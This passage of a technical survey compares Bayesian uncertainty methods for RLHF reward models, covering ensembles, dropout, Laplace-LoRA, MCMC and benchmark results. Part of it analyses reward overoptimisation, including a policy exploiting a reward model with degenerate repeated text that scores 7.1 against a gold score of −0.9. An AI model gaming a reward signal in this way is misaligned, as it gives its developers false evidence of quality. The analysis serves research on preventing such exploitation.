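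Here $x_i$ is an input, $\tilde y_i$ is its label plus fresh random noise, and $\tilde\theta_k$ is a random draw from the prior. The penalty pulls the weights towards $\tilde\theta_k$. Each solution is then an exact sample from the posterior. The samples vary because of the label noise where there are data, and because of the random prior draws where there are none. For neural networks, Osband and colleagues recommend a variant in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training makes the sums agree on the data, but the random networks can keep them different elsewhere. The samples are no longer exact for neural networks, and nobody has a comparable theorem for Bradley-Terry comparisons.

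Reward-model ensembles usually implement only part of this recipe. Changing the fine-tuning seed alters the initial weights of the new layers and the order of the data. Resampling the comparisons with replacement (the bootstrap) perturbs the data, as the noisy labels do. *RewardUQ* penalises each small head's distance from its own random starting point, which keeps the heads different from one another. The starting point serves as $\tilde\theta_k$, but *RewardUQ* adds no noise to the labels. However, a network's starting values are scaled to make training work, not to express beliefs about rewards.

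Changing the pretraining seed makes ensemble members differ most, because it changes the features as well as how the head combines them. Eisenstein and colleagues did this, but it requires pretraining a separate language model for each member. Members that share one pretrained model start from nearly the same weights and may all converge to the same mode. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this is why their ensembles of fine-tuned text classifiers brought no benefit.

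Compute and storage determine most of these choices. A full ensemble of $K$ networks needs $K$ times as much training, storage and scoring as a single network. A smaller version uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own corrections and head, which take little storage, but scoring a response still requires a separate pass through the network for each member.

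The version that takes the least compute to train shares everything except the heads. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on one language model of 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned the shared model along with the heads, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They trained this model for one epoch (one pass over the data) and each of the three models in their full ensemble for three, so the full ensemble took roughly nine times as much compute to train. The heads differ only in their random starting weights. Stopping after one epoch probably helps to preserve those differences, but the heads cannot differ in the features they use.

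### Dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At every training step it sets a random fraction $p$ of a layer's outputs to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average the same. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The model scores the same response many times, each time with a new random set of outputs zeroed, and the spread of the scores is the uncertainty estimate. Samplawski and colleagues use $p = 0.1$ and score each response ten times.

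For a linear head with weights $w_i$ and features $z_i$, a mask on the features gives the score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 z_i^2}.$$

This formula does not include the amount of training data. A feature adds to the spread in proportion to its contribution to the score, whether that contribution was learned from ten comparisons or ten thousand. The tail is bounded because only finitely many masks exist, and it looks roughly Gaussian when many features contribute about equally.

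In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted dropout as variational inference, a Bayesian technique that searches a family of simple distributions for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by KL divergence. In the dropout family, each unit's weights are either at their trained values or at zero. Ordinary training with dropout then approximates the search for the closest member.

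*Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) identifies a flaw in interpreting dropout as variational inference. The dropout distribution assigns positive probability to weights of exactly zero, while a posterior with a smooth density assigns them none. The KL divergence between the two is therefore undefined and cannot be minimised.

A more practical criticism is that the dropout spread doesn't shrink towards zero as data accumulates. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Dropout training minimises an average loss, which duplicates don't change, whereas an exact posterior would narrow because each repeated observation counts as further evidence. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but new labels from the same source also leave the average loss almost unchanged once there are enough of them, so the spread settles at a fixed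 level. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes this to the fixed form of the dropout distribution, a mixture with a set rate and components of set variance.

Learning the dropout rate from the data removes part of the problem. With a fixed rate, the spread may still be good enough to rank inputs by uncertainty. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), dropout's estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell within a narrow range, which might be adequate for a task that only needs to find the most uncertain input. A ranking is not enough for a cautious rule that subtracts the uncertainty from a reward, because the result depends on the size of both.

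The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward model. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons directly and treats

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

as the implied reward, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. A dropout layer just before the final layer of the language model yields a different probability for the response, and so a different reward, under each mask. Training costs no more than for one model. Scoring takes one pass per mask if dropout acts throughout the network, but with dropout only before the final layer a program can reuse the rest of the computation.

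### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained model and asks how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. At the peak of the log-posterior the slope is zero, so the first informative term is the curvature. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-posterior at that point. Keeping only the terms up to the second order gives

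$$\log p(\theta\mid D) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

which is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Sharp curvature in some direction means that the data pin the weights down there, and the Gaussian is narrow. The method requires no change to training.

#### The Bayesian linear head

The calculation is simplest when the language model is frozen and only a linear head is uncertain. The reward is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the feature vector of a prompt and response. With $d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$ for the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response in comparison $i$, the curvature is

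$$H = \rho I + \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \sigma(\hat\theta^\top d_i)\big(1-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top d_i)\big),$$

and the reward of a response has variance $z^\top H^{-1} z$. The weight $w_i$, at most 0.25, reflects how much information the comparison carries. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the method to a head of about 512 parameters, for which $H$ has only 262,144 entries. The square root of this variance has the same form as the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, with the prior and the weights $w_i$ made explicit.

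*RewardUQ* omits the weights to avoid recomputing the sum whenever $\hat\theta$ changes, so every comparison counts as 1 instead of at most 0.25. In directions with plenty of data, this makes the standard deviation at most half of what the weighted formula would give. Directions without data keep their full prior spread. *RewardUQ* multiplies its standard deviations by an adjustable constant, but one constant can't correct both kinds of direction, which matters for anyone who uses the result as a penalty.

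Comparisons also leave an arbitrary constant in the reward undetermined. Features that describe only the prompt are the same for both responses, so they cancel in $d_i$, and their weights keep their prior uncertainty however much feedback arrives. This uncertainty adds to the variance of the reward for every response to the prompt, unless $z - z_{\text{ref}}$ replaces $z$ to measure each response against a baseline.

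A Gaussian has thin, symmetric tails, but the exact posterior can be lopsided, especially when the labels are unanimous. Suppose there is a single feature with a standard Gaussian prior on its weight, and the response with one more unit of the feature wins all 100 comparisons. The posterior peaks at a weight of 3.36. The Laplace approximation gives about 1% probability to weights above 4.5, while the exact posterior gives them about 2.4%. For a response with a negative amount of this feature, large weights mean low reward, so the Laplace approximation understates how bad the response could be.

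#### Laplace-LoRA

A frozen network leaves out any uncertainty about the features. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, extended the Laplace approximation to the LoRA corrections throughout a network. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model these have about 6 million parameters, and their full curvature matrix would fill 144 terabytes. The algorithm, Laplace-LoRA, therefore simplifies the matrix:

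1. Fine-tune the LoRA corrections in the usual way and keep the final weights.
2. Replace the second derivatives with the Fisher information $F$, an average of products of gradients. Unlike the raw second derivatives, $F$ can never make a variance negative. The covariance becomes $(F + \rho I)^{-1}$.
3. Treat each layer as independent of the others, and approximate its block of $F$ by combining one small matrix for the layer's inputs with another for its output gradients. Even one of these can be 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the original weight matrix, so keep only a low-rank version.
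4. Choose the prior precision $\rho$ that gives the training data the highest estimated probability under the model, averaged over the weights. This needs no separate validation data.
5. For a new input, approximate the network's output as a linear function of the weights. If $J$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the output is Gaussian with variance $J(F+\rho I)^{-1}J^\top$.

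The fourth step has a large effect on the tail. In a direction without data, the standard deviation of the weights is $1/\sqrt\rho$, and the method chooses $\rho$ mainly from directions with data. It then applies this estimate to directions without data by assuming that all weights share one typical size.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a reward model in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. The same steps work because the Bradley-Terry model already defines a probability for each label. Each response gets a Gaussian reward centred on its ordinary score. They then subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from that score.

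They also combine Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble. If member $i$ has variance $\Lambda_i$, their formula gives the average of $n$ members a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \Lambda_i$. For five members with a variance of 1 each, that is 0.2. The formula assumes the members' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on the same labels, and it leaves out differences between the members' mean scores. If each member instead represents one part of the posterior, the combined variance is the average of the $\Lambda_i$ plus the variance of the mean scores, which is at least 1 in the example.

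In tests by Samplawski and colleagues, Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory than the other methods, and the gap grew with model size. The methods that draw ten samples needed no more memory than a single model, because they process the samples one after another, but they were much slower than a single pass.

A relative of the Laplace approximation updates the Gaussian after every comparison. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, do this for control tasks with an extended Kalman filter. They confine the weights to 200 directions, found from the path the weights take during an initial training run, so the approximation includes no uncertainty outside those directions. Each update shifts the mean towards the new label and narrows the covariance without revisiting old data, and it ran about five times as fast as retraining an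 ensemble of five. The filter replaces the randomness of a label with Gaussian noise of variance 0.07. The Bradley-Terry variance for a near tie is 0.25, so such a comparison counts as at least three and a half times as informative as it would under the exact formula.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

MCMC makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It runs a random walk that, in the long run, visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability, and it keeps some of the visited points as samples. The walk uses only the gradient of the log-posterior and ratios of posterior densities, neither of which depends on the intractable denominator of Bayes' rule.

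Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most accurate version in common use. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions:

1. Give the particle a random velocity.
2. Follow its motion for a fixed time, in many small "leapfrog" steps that each use the gradient over the full data set.
3. Compare the particle's total energy at the end with its energy at the start. Exact motion would conserve it, so any increase is a numerical error. Accept the new position with a probability that falls as the increase grows, and otherwise stay at the old one.
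4. Record the position and begin again with a new velocity.

The third step, the Metropolis correction, makes the samples exact in the limit. It is also one reason HMC needs so much computation, because large steps cause large energy errors and the algorithm then rejects most proposals. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) ran HMC on a small image classifier. The average acceptance probability was 72% with a step size of 0.00001 and 22% with a step size of 0.0001. At the smaller step size, each sample took about 70,000 passes over the data. The full run of 720 samples used the equivalent of 50 million epochs on 512 specialised processors, compared with 25,000 epochs for an ensemble of 50 networks.

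Stochastic-gradient MCMC replaces the full gradient with an estimate $\hat g$ from a small batch of data and drops the Metropolis correction. Its simplest form, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, looks almost like ordinary training:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\hat g + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise keeps the weights wandering around a peak instead of settling on it. Izmailov and colleagues ran this version for 50,000 epochs in total, a thousandth of the cost of HMC, but they call such methods "fundamentally biased". The size of one bias is easy to compute. For a Gaussian posterior with precision $h$, the variance comes out too large by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon h/4)$, even with exact gradients, and the randomness of the batches inflates it further.

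A finite set of samples also limits how accurately the tail can be estimated. CVaR at $q = 0.1$ from 100 samples is the average of the worst ten, and because successive samples are correlated, those ten carry less information than ten independent draws. If the walk never reaches a distant mode, the samples omit it entirely. Comparing several walks from different starting points can reveal this problem, although they may all miss the same mode.

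Sampling only the last layer makes MCMC feasible. Zhou and Biyik tested this variant on networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, and the chain still needed more than a thousand steps after every new label. Training took over 40 times as long as with their filter and roughly eight times as long as with the ensemble.

MCMC is easier for a language reward model trained once on a fixed data set, because the language model can compute the features of every response in advance and doesn't have to run again at each step of the chain. Storing the feature differences between the two responses in each of 62,000 comparisons, with 4,096 features each, takes about a gigabyte. With a Bradley-Terry likelihood and a Gaussian prior, the log-posterior of a linear head also has a single peak, so there are no distant modes to miss. Last-layer MCMC can therefore remove most of the approximation error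 for the head, but it still treats the features as known.

### A head with two features

A very small example shows what these methods do where data are plentiful and where there are none. Suppose that the reward is $\theta_1 z_1 + \theta_2 z_2$ and that the prior precision is 1 for both weights. People have made 100 comparisons, and in each one the two responses differed by one unit of feature 1 and not at all in feature 2. Giving each comparison the maximum weight of 0.25, the curvature matrix is

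$$H = 100\times 0.25\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}26&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of a response's reward is $z_1^2/26 + z_2^2$, so the standard deviation is about 0.20 per unit of feature 1 and 1 per unit of feature 2, the latter entirely from the prior. If the response with more of feature 1 won 74 of the 100 comparisons, the estimate of $\theta_1$ is almost exactly 1. The proper weight at that value is 0.197 rather than 0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22 per unit of feature 1. MCMC would give roughly the same result because the posterior is nearly Gaussian here. Using 0.25 simplifies the arithmetic and doesn't change the conclusions.

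The other methods can give answers very different from this one. For the ensembles below, we treat each comparison as a Gaussian measurement with a precision of 0.25, so that the formula from Osband and colleagues applies, and we assume a large number of members. For dropout, the trained weights are 1 and 0.

| Method | Standard deviation per unit of feature 1 | Per unit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
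| Laplace | 0.20 | 1 |
| Laplace with every comparison counted as 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Ensemble with noisy labels and random priors | 0.20 | 1 |
| Ensemble with random priors only | 0.04 | 1 |
| Ensemble with noisy labels only | 0.19 | 0 |
| Ensemble with different seeds only | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Three of the methods give no uncertainty about feature 2, even though the data contain no information about it. In each, the weight on feature 2 ends up at zero and nothing moves it from there. This is the more serious error for a cautious decision, because an unfamiliar response then looks perfectly safe. The contrast would be less stark in a real network, because its features are rarely so neatly separated and its weights rarely reach exactly zero.

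#### What a penalised optimiser does with it

Even the correct posterior for this head gives an optimiser a great deal of freedom. Suppose that the estimated weight is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, and that the optimiser can produce responses with $t$ units of feature 1. With a penalty of two standard deviations, the score is

$$t - 2\times\frac{t}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.61\,t.$$

The penalised score rises without limit as $t$ increases, because the estimated reward and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to $t$. The penalty makes the slope gentler but leaves it constant. CVaR behaves the same way because it is equivalent to such a penalty here. The slope would turn negative only if the penalty exceeded $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, standard deviations, which corresponds to a CVaR tail fraction of about one in two million. Above that value the optimiser would not move along feature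 1 at all, although the comparisons show that a small increase is an improvement.

A penalty of one times the variance gives $t - t^2/26$, which peaks at 6.5 when $t = 13$, so the optimiser stops at 13 units. Having a stopping point is an advantage of variance penalties, but its location has little to do with where the reward model stops being reliable. The comparisons only involved differences of one unit. With 1,000 comparisons of the same kind, the optimiser would stop at 125.5 units, even though the added comparisons would provide no more information about responses that far out.

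This happens because every reward function in this posterior is a straight line. In the example from Gao and colleagues, where longer answers are better only up to a point, feature 1 would be length. The posterior includes many slopes, but no curve that rises and then falls. More data narrow the range of slopes and make the optimiser less conservative. The model is misspecified, so a better approximation to the same posterior would not help.

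#### An exploit that looks familiar

The features can also mislead. Yang and colleagues show a response from an overoptimised language model that degenerates into repetitions of "quality and quality and ensure". The learned reward model scores it at 7.1 and the gold reward model at −0.9. Suppose a frozen network represents such text as three units of feature 1 and none of feature 2, exactly as it would represent a very good answer. The head predicts a reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.59, so the score after a penalty of two standard deviations is 1.82. A genuine but slightly unusual answer, with one unit of feature 1 and half a unit of feature 2, has a predicted reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Its penalised score is −0.07, far below that of the repetitive text.

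The variance $z^\top H^{-1}z$ depends on the text only through $z$, so even a very strange response gets a low variance if the network maps it onto a direction that the comparisons have covered. Further comparisons between ordinary responses worsen the problem by lowering the exploit's standard deviation, which is only 0.19 after 1,000 of them. Labelling the exploit as bad would lower the weight on feature 1, but it would also lower the scores of good answers, because the head cannot distinguish them from the exploit.

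To detect such an exploit, a method has to represent uncertainty about the layers that compute the features. Laplace-LoRA can do this because its variance depends on gradients in every adapted layer, which may be unusual even when the final features are not. Ensembles whose members have separate LoRA corrections or separate pretraining can also map the exploit to different features in different members, but they are not guaranteed to.

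## How accurate the approximations are, near the training data and away from it

Measuring a method's approximation error requires a near-exact posterior for comparison. Researchers have produced these only for fairly small networks, so most of the evidence comes from classifiers of images and short texts. Developers use the same approximations for reward models, and a classifier's class probabilities correspond to the preference probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model.

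### Distance from a near-exact posterior

The best-known reference is the HMC run by Izmailov and colleagues. Their networks classify small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The researchers tested them on ordinary photographs and on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. For each method, they averaged the predicted class probabilities over all samples or ensemble members, then compared the averages with those from HMC using two measures. Agreement is the share of images for which both give the same top class. Total variation is half the sum of absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images, so 0 means identical predictions.

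| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against two others | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
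| Langevin dynamics with momentum and a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussian weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The top row shows how much independent HMC chains differ from one another, which gives a sense of the noise in the reference. On ordinary images, the ensemble and the stochastic-gradient samplers are not much further from HMC than one chain is from the others. On corrupted images, the distances nearly double, and the ensemble picks a different class from HMC about one time in five. The approximations are therefore worst away from the training data, where an optimiser is likely to take a reward model, although the HMC chains also differ more from one another there.

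Both measures compare only average predictions, so they can miss differences in the tail. Suppose HMC and another method both give the correct class of an image an average probability of 0.7. One method's samples might all give 0.7, while 70% of the other's give 1 and the rest give 0. The total variation would be zero, but the average over the worst tenth of the samples would be 0.7 for the first method and 0 for the second. In practice, for some test images, some HMC samples give the true class a probability near 1 and others give it a probability near 0.

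The reference is also imperfect. A standard convergence check compares variation between chains with variation within each chain, and a ratio near 1 suggests that a single chain covers the same range of predictions as several. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 had a ratio below 1.1, but some weights had very large ratios, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space. Seligmann and colleagues also mention the criticism that the chains' predictions agree too little for the samples to represent the true posterior faithfully.

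They nevertheless used the same samples in 2023 to rank a wider set of methods, and the ensemble did less well. On corrupted inputs, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training, both came closer to HMC than an ensemble of ordinary networks did. Ensembles of such single-peak approximations came closest, which suggests that the width of each peak matters as well as the number of peaks. A Laplace approximation of the last layer was only slightly closer to HMC than a single network was.

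### Why the near-exact posterior did badly on corrupted images

HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary photographs but six percentage points less accurate on corrupted ones, where it did no better than a single network. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC was 44% accurate and a single network was 69% accurate. A better approximation of this posterior would therefore have made predictions on the corrupted images worse.

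Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the training data leave unconstrained. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their value is always zero. A first-layer weight $w$ attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero in every training example and has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights $W'$, Bayes' rule gives

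$$p(w, W' \mid D) = p(w)\,p(W' \mid D).$$

If a corner pixel is dark in every training image, the posterior for its weight $w$ equals the prior, however many digits are in the training set. If noise then lights up that pixel at test time, each posterior sample multiplies it by a random draw from the prior and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes $w$ to zero, so the pixel has no effect on the network's output.

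If an exact linear relation among the inputs holds in every training example, the data leave some combination of their weights unconstrained. A pixel that is black in every training image is a special case. If two inputs are always equal, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and under independent Gaussian priors with the same variance, the difference keeps its prior distribution.

For a linear reward head, random weights with mean zero would affect only the spread of the posterior, but in a network with non-linear units they also shift the mean. One such unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. If its input would be exactly 0 on a clean image and the corruption adds a random term with a standard deviation of 1, the unit's average output rises from 0 to 0.40, and later layers receive a signal that they never received in training.

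In experiments on corrupted digits, brightness and fog reduced one HMC-sampled network to random guessing, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy. With convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, HMC was nearly 20 points less accurate than either the ensemble or a single network. On a different collection of natural photographs, however, HMC beat the single network but not the ensemble.

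Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a new prior that gives little variance to weight directions orthogonal to the training data. The improvement came from changing the prior, which shows that the problem was misspecification rather than approximation error.

Accuracy measures the average prediction, but a cautious decision rule also uses the spread across posterior samples. Weights that keep their prior, as with feature 2 in the two-feature head, make the samples disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and this disagreement serves as a warning. Ordinary training removes the warning by setting those weights to zero, and the improved prior weakens it. A developer who picks an approximation for its accuracy on shifted data may therefore pick one with too narrow a tail.

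### Realistic shifts in 2023

Artificial noise is a rather special kind of unfamiliarity. Seligmann and colleagues used six data sets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications: wildlife cameras in new places, satellite images from different years, product reviews by new customers. They measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

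$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Removing the absolute value gives a signed version, which is negative when a model is mostly overconfident. The sign matters for cautious decisions because an overconfident model makes a bad option look safe, while an underconfident one only makes the decision-maker miss some gains.

On the image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate and less overconfident than single models, and were sometimes underconfident. On the two text tasks, which used a fine-tuned transformer called DistilBERT, ensembling did not improve accuracy and almost never improved calibration. Variational inference was the most accurate approach on text, but on the product reviews it was significantly more overconfident than an ordinary network. Reward models are also fine-tuned transformers, so the text results are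 more relevant to them than the image results, though the text results come from only two data sets and one small architecture.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Many studies test an uncertainty estimate by checking whether it is higher on inputs from a different data set. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, examined whether methods that pass this test also indicate where their predictions are wrong. They measured this using regret, the amount by which a prediction's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction. Calculating regret requires the true distribution of labels for each input, which a data set with one label per input can't provide. They therefore used data sets in which many people labelled each image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs.

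Two images from their paper illustrate the idea. People split evenly on whether the first shows a cat or a dog, and the classifier predicts 50% for each. Its expected loss is high (0.69 nats), but its regret is zero because no other prediction would have a lower expected loss. Everyone agrees that the second image shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" only 55%. Its expected loss is lower (0.60 nats), but all of it is regret.

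The benchmark compares fourteen methods. To score regret, it accepts the inputs with the lowest epistemic uncertainty, computes their average regret, and averages this over every share of accepted inputs. It then rescales the result so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. For unfamiliar inputs, the score is the probability that a random image from another data set receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. A third task, active learning, uses the uncertainty estimate to choose which images to label next and records the accuracy after retraining. The table gives results for six of the methods, with ranks among the fourteen in brackets. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and Brier loss is the squared error of the probabilities.

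| Method | Detecting similar but unfamiliar images | Active learning | Regret, log loss (lower is better) | Regret, Brier loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.902 (1) | 0.831 (1) | 0.478 (8) | 0.163 (4) |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.872 (4) | 0.775 (8) | 0.476 (7) | 0.186 (6) |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 0.834 (8) | 0.786 (5) | 0.540 (10) | 0.214 (8) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.798 (4) | 0.246 (2) | 0.145 (1) |
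| Variational inference | 0.831 (9) | 0.623 (14) | 0.375 (4) | 0.156 (3) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.807 (3) | 0.153 (1) | 0.264 (13) |

The ensemble ranked first at detecting unfamiliar images but eighth at locating regret under log loss, while SWAG ranked eleventh at detection and second on regret. Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between detection and regret was 0.18 for similar data sets and 0.04 for very different ones. Random variation between training runs does not explain the weak correlation, because the regret rankings from different seeds correlated at 0.93. The correlation between detection and regret was also weak on eight smaller image collections, with a median of 0.21 after the researchers excluded three with unstable rankings. It was stronger, at 0.64 and 0.47, for estimating people's ages from photos of their faces.

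The tasks conflict even in theory. The ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs ranks them by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, the ratio of their probability under the new data to that under the training data. This ratio does not involve the labels or the predictions, so a very unusual response that a reward model happens to score correctly has a high ratio and no regret, while an ordinary-looking response with a badly inflated score has a low ratio and high regret. Methods built for detection can also work without a posterior. In tests by Izmailov and colleagues, a method based on distances between feature vectors separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers with a score of 0.991, compared with 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for an ensemble.

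The ranking of methods also depends on the loss. Evidential networks, which are trained to output a distribution over class probabilities directly, ranked first at locating regret under log loss but thirteenth under Brier loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, argue that an uncertainty measure should be derived from the loss that matters for the task. In their framework, epistemic uncertainty is the average loss that a predictor would save by learning the true probabilities. Suppose a posterior puts half its weight on 90% of annotators preferring response A to response B, and the other half on 60%. Under log loss, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.063 nats. Under a loss that counts only wrong guesses about which response is preferred, it is zero, because A is the better guess either way. A cautious decision-maker also needs to know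 how bad A could be, which depends on the reward itself and is not measured by either number.

The regret scores depend only on how a method ranks inputs by uncertainty, but a cautious penalty also uses the size of the uncertainties. The researchers measured regret on ordinary test images and used unfamiliar images only to test detection. Most of the unfamiliar images belong to none of the classifier's classes, so a regret for them would have little meaning. The benchmark therefore does not show how well any method estimates the size of its error far from the training data.

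Even on familiar images, separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helped little. For thirteen of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate was better than the epistemic one at identifying images with high log-loss regret, although sometimes by a tiny margin. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the true quantities are strongly correlated on this data set, at 0.87, because classifiers tend to go wrong on images that people also find ambiguous. On two of the smaller collections, where expected loss and regret did diverge, combining a method's two estimates typically brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal ordering than its best single estimate did.

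More training data reduced regret but did not make it much easier to locate. In one series of networks, average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000, and dropout's score for locating it improved from 0.75 to 0.45 (lower is better). A network with 45,000 labels had an average regret of 0.34 nats, but dropout's score was worse, at 0.54. That network used a different training recipe, so the worse score may not be due to the data alone.

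### Errors that the spread leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain why a method can miss its own errors. They start from the classical decomposition of expected squared error. Let $f$ be the true function, $\hat f$ a trained network's prediction, $\bar f$ the average prediction over all possible training sets and seeds, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels. Then

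$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (f-\bar f)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f).$$

The middle term is the squared bias, an error that retraining on similar data would repeat. It is epistemic, since a better model or more data could remove it, but the spread of an ensemble or a posterior measures only variance. Researchers usually train the network to estimate the noise as well, and that estimate then includes the squared bias. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member of an ensemble is off by 0.5 in the same direction, each member will estimate a noise variance of about 0.26, and the ensemble will show no disagreement.

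The researchers demonstrated this on a curve with a single input, which oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its members modelled the misfit as noise and agreed closely, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the prediction was wrong. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no separate noise output, but it can make a similar error. Where it cannot fit a real preference, the fitted reward gap shrinks towards zero, as it would for a pair on which annotators are divided.

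Part of the variance goes missing too. It divides into the variation between seeds on one data set and the variation between data sets:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(\hat f \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}[\hat f \mid D]\big).$$

To measure both parts, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 data sets from the known curve and trained ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten, trained on one data set, captured only the variation between seeds. Every other method they tested also underestimated the total variation, including ensembles trained on resampled data. A Bayesian could object to this standard because a posterior describes what to believe given the observed data set, and need not match the variation across possible data sets. However, the two usually nearly match when there is plenty of data and the model is correct,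 so a large shortfall would still be a bad sign.

The parts also respond differently to more data. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that, in simulations with 200 to 1,000 training points, the variance between data sets was roughly inversely proportional to the number of points, while the variance between seeds hardly depended on it. If this holds for reward models, the spread of an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds would indicate little about how much feedback supports a score.

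Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking separately for bias on held-out data. If a Gaussian approximation has the right mean but too small a standard deviation, its CVaR is too high, so a decision-maker who follows this advice would treat the computed CVaR as optimistic. Bias is harder to check for in a reward model, because ordinary held-out comparisons do not reveal the errors that optimisation exposes.

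### Fine-tuned language models and the worst few per cent

Most of the networks so far were small by current standards, but Samplawski and colleagues tested Bayesian versions of LoRA on Qwen3 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, some about images.

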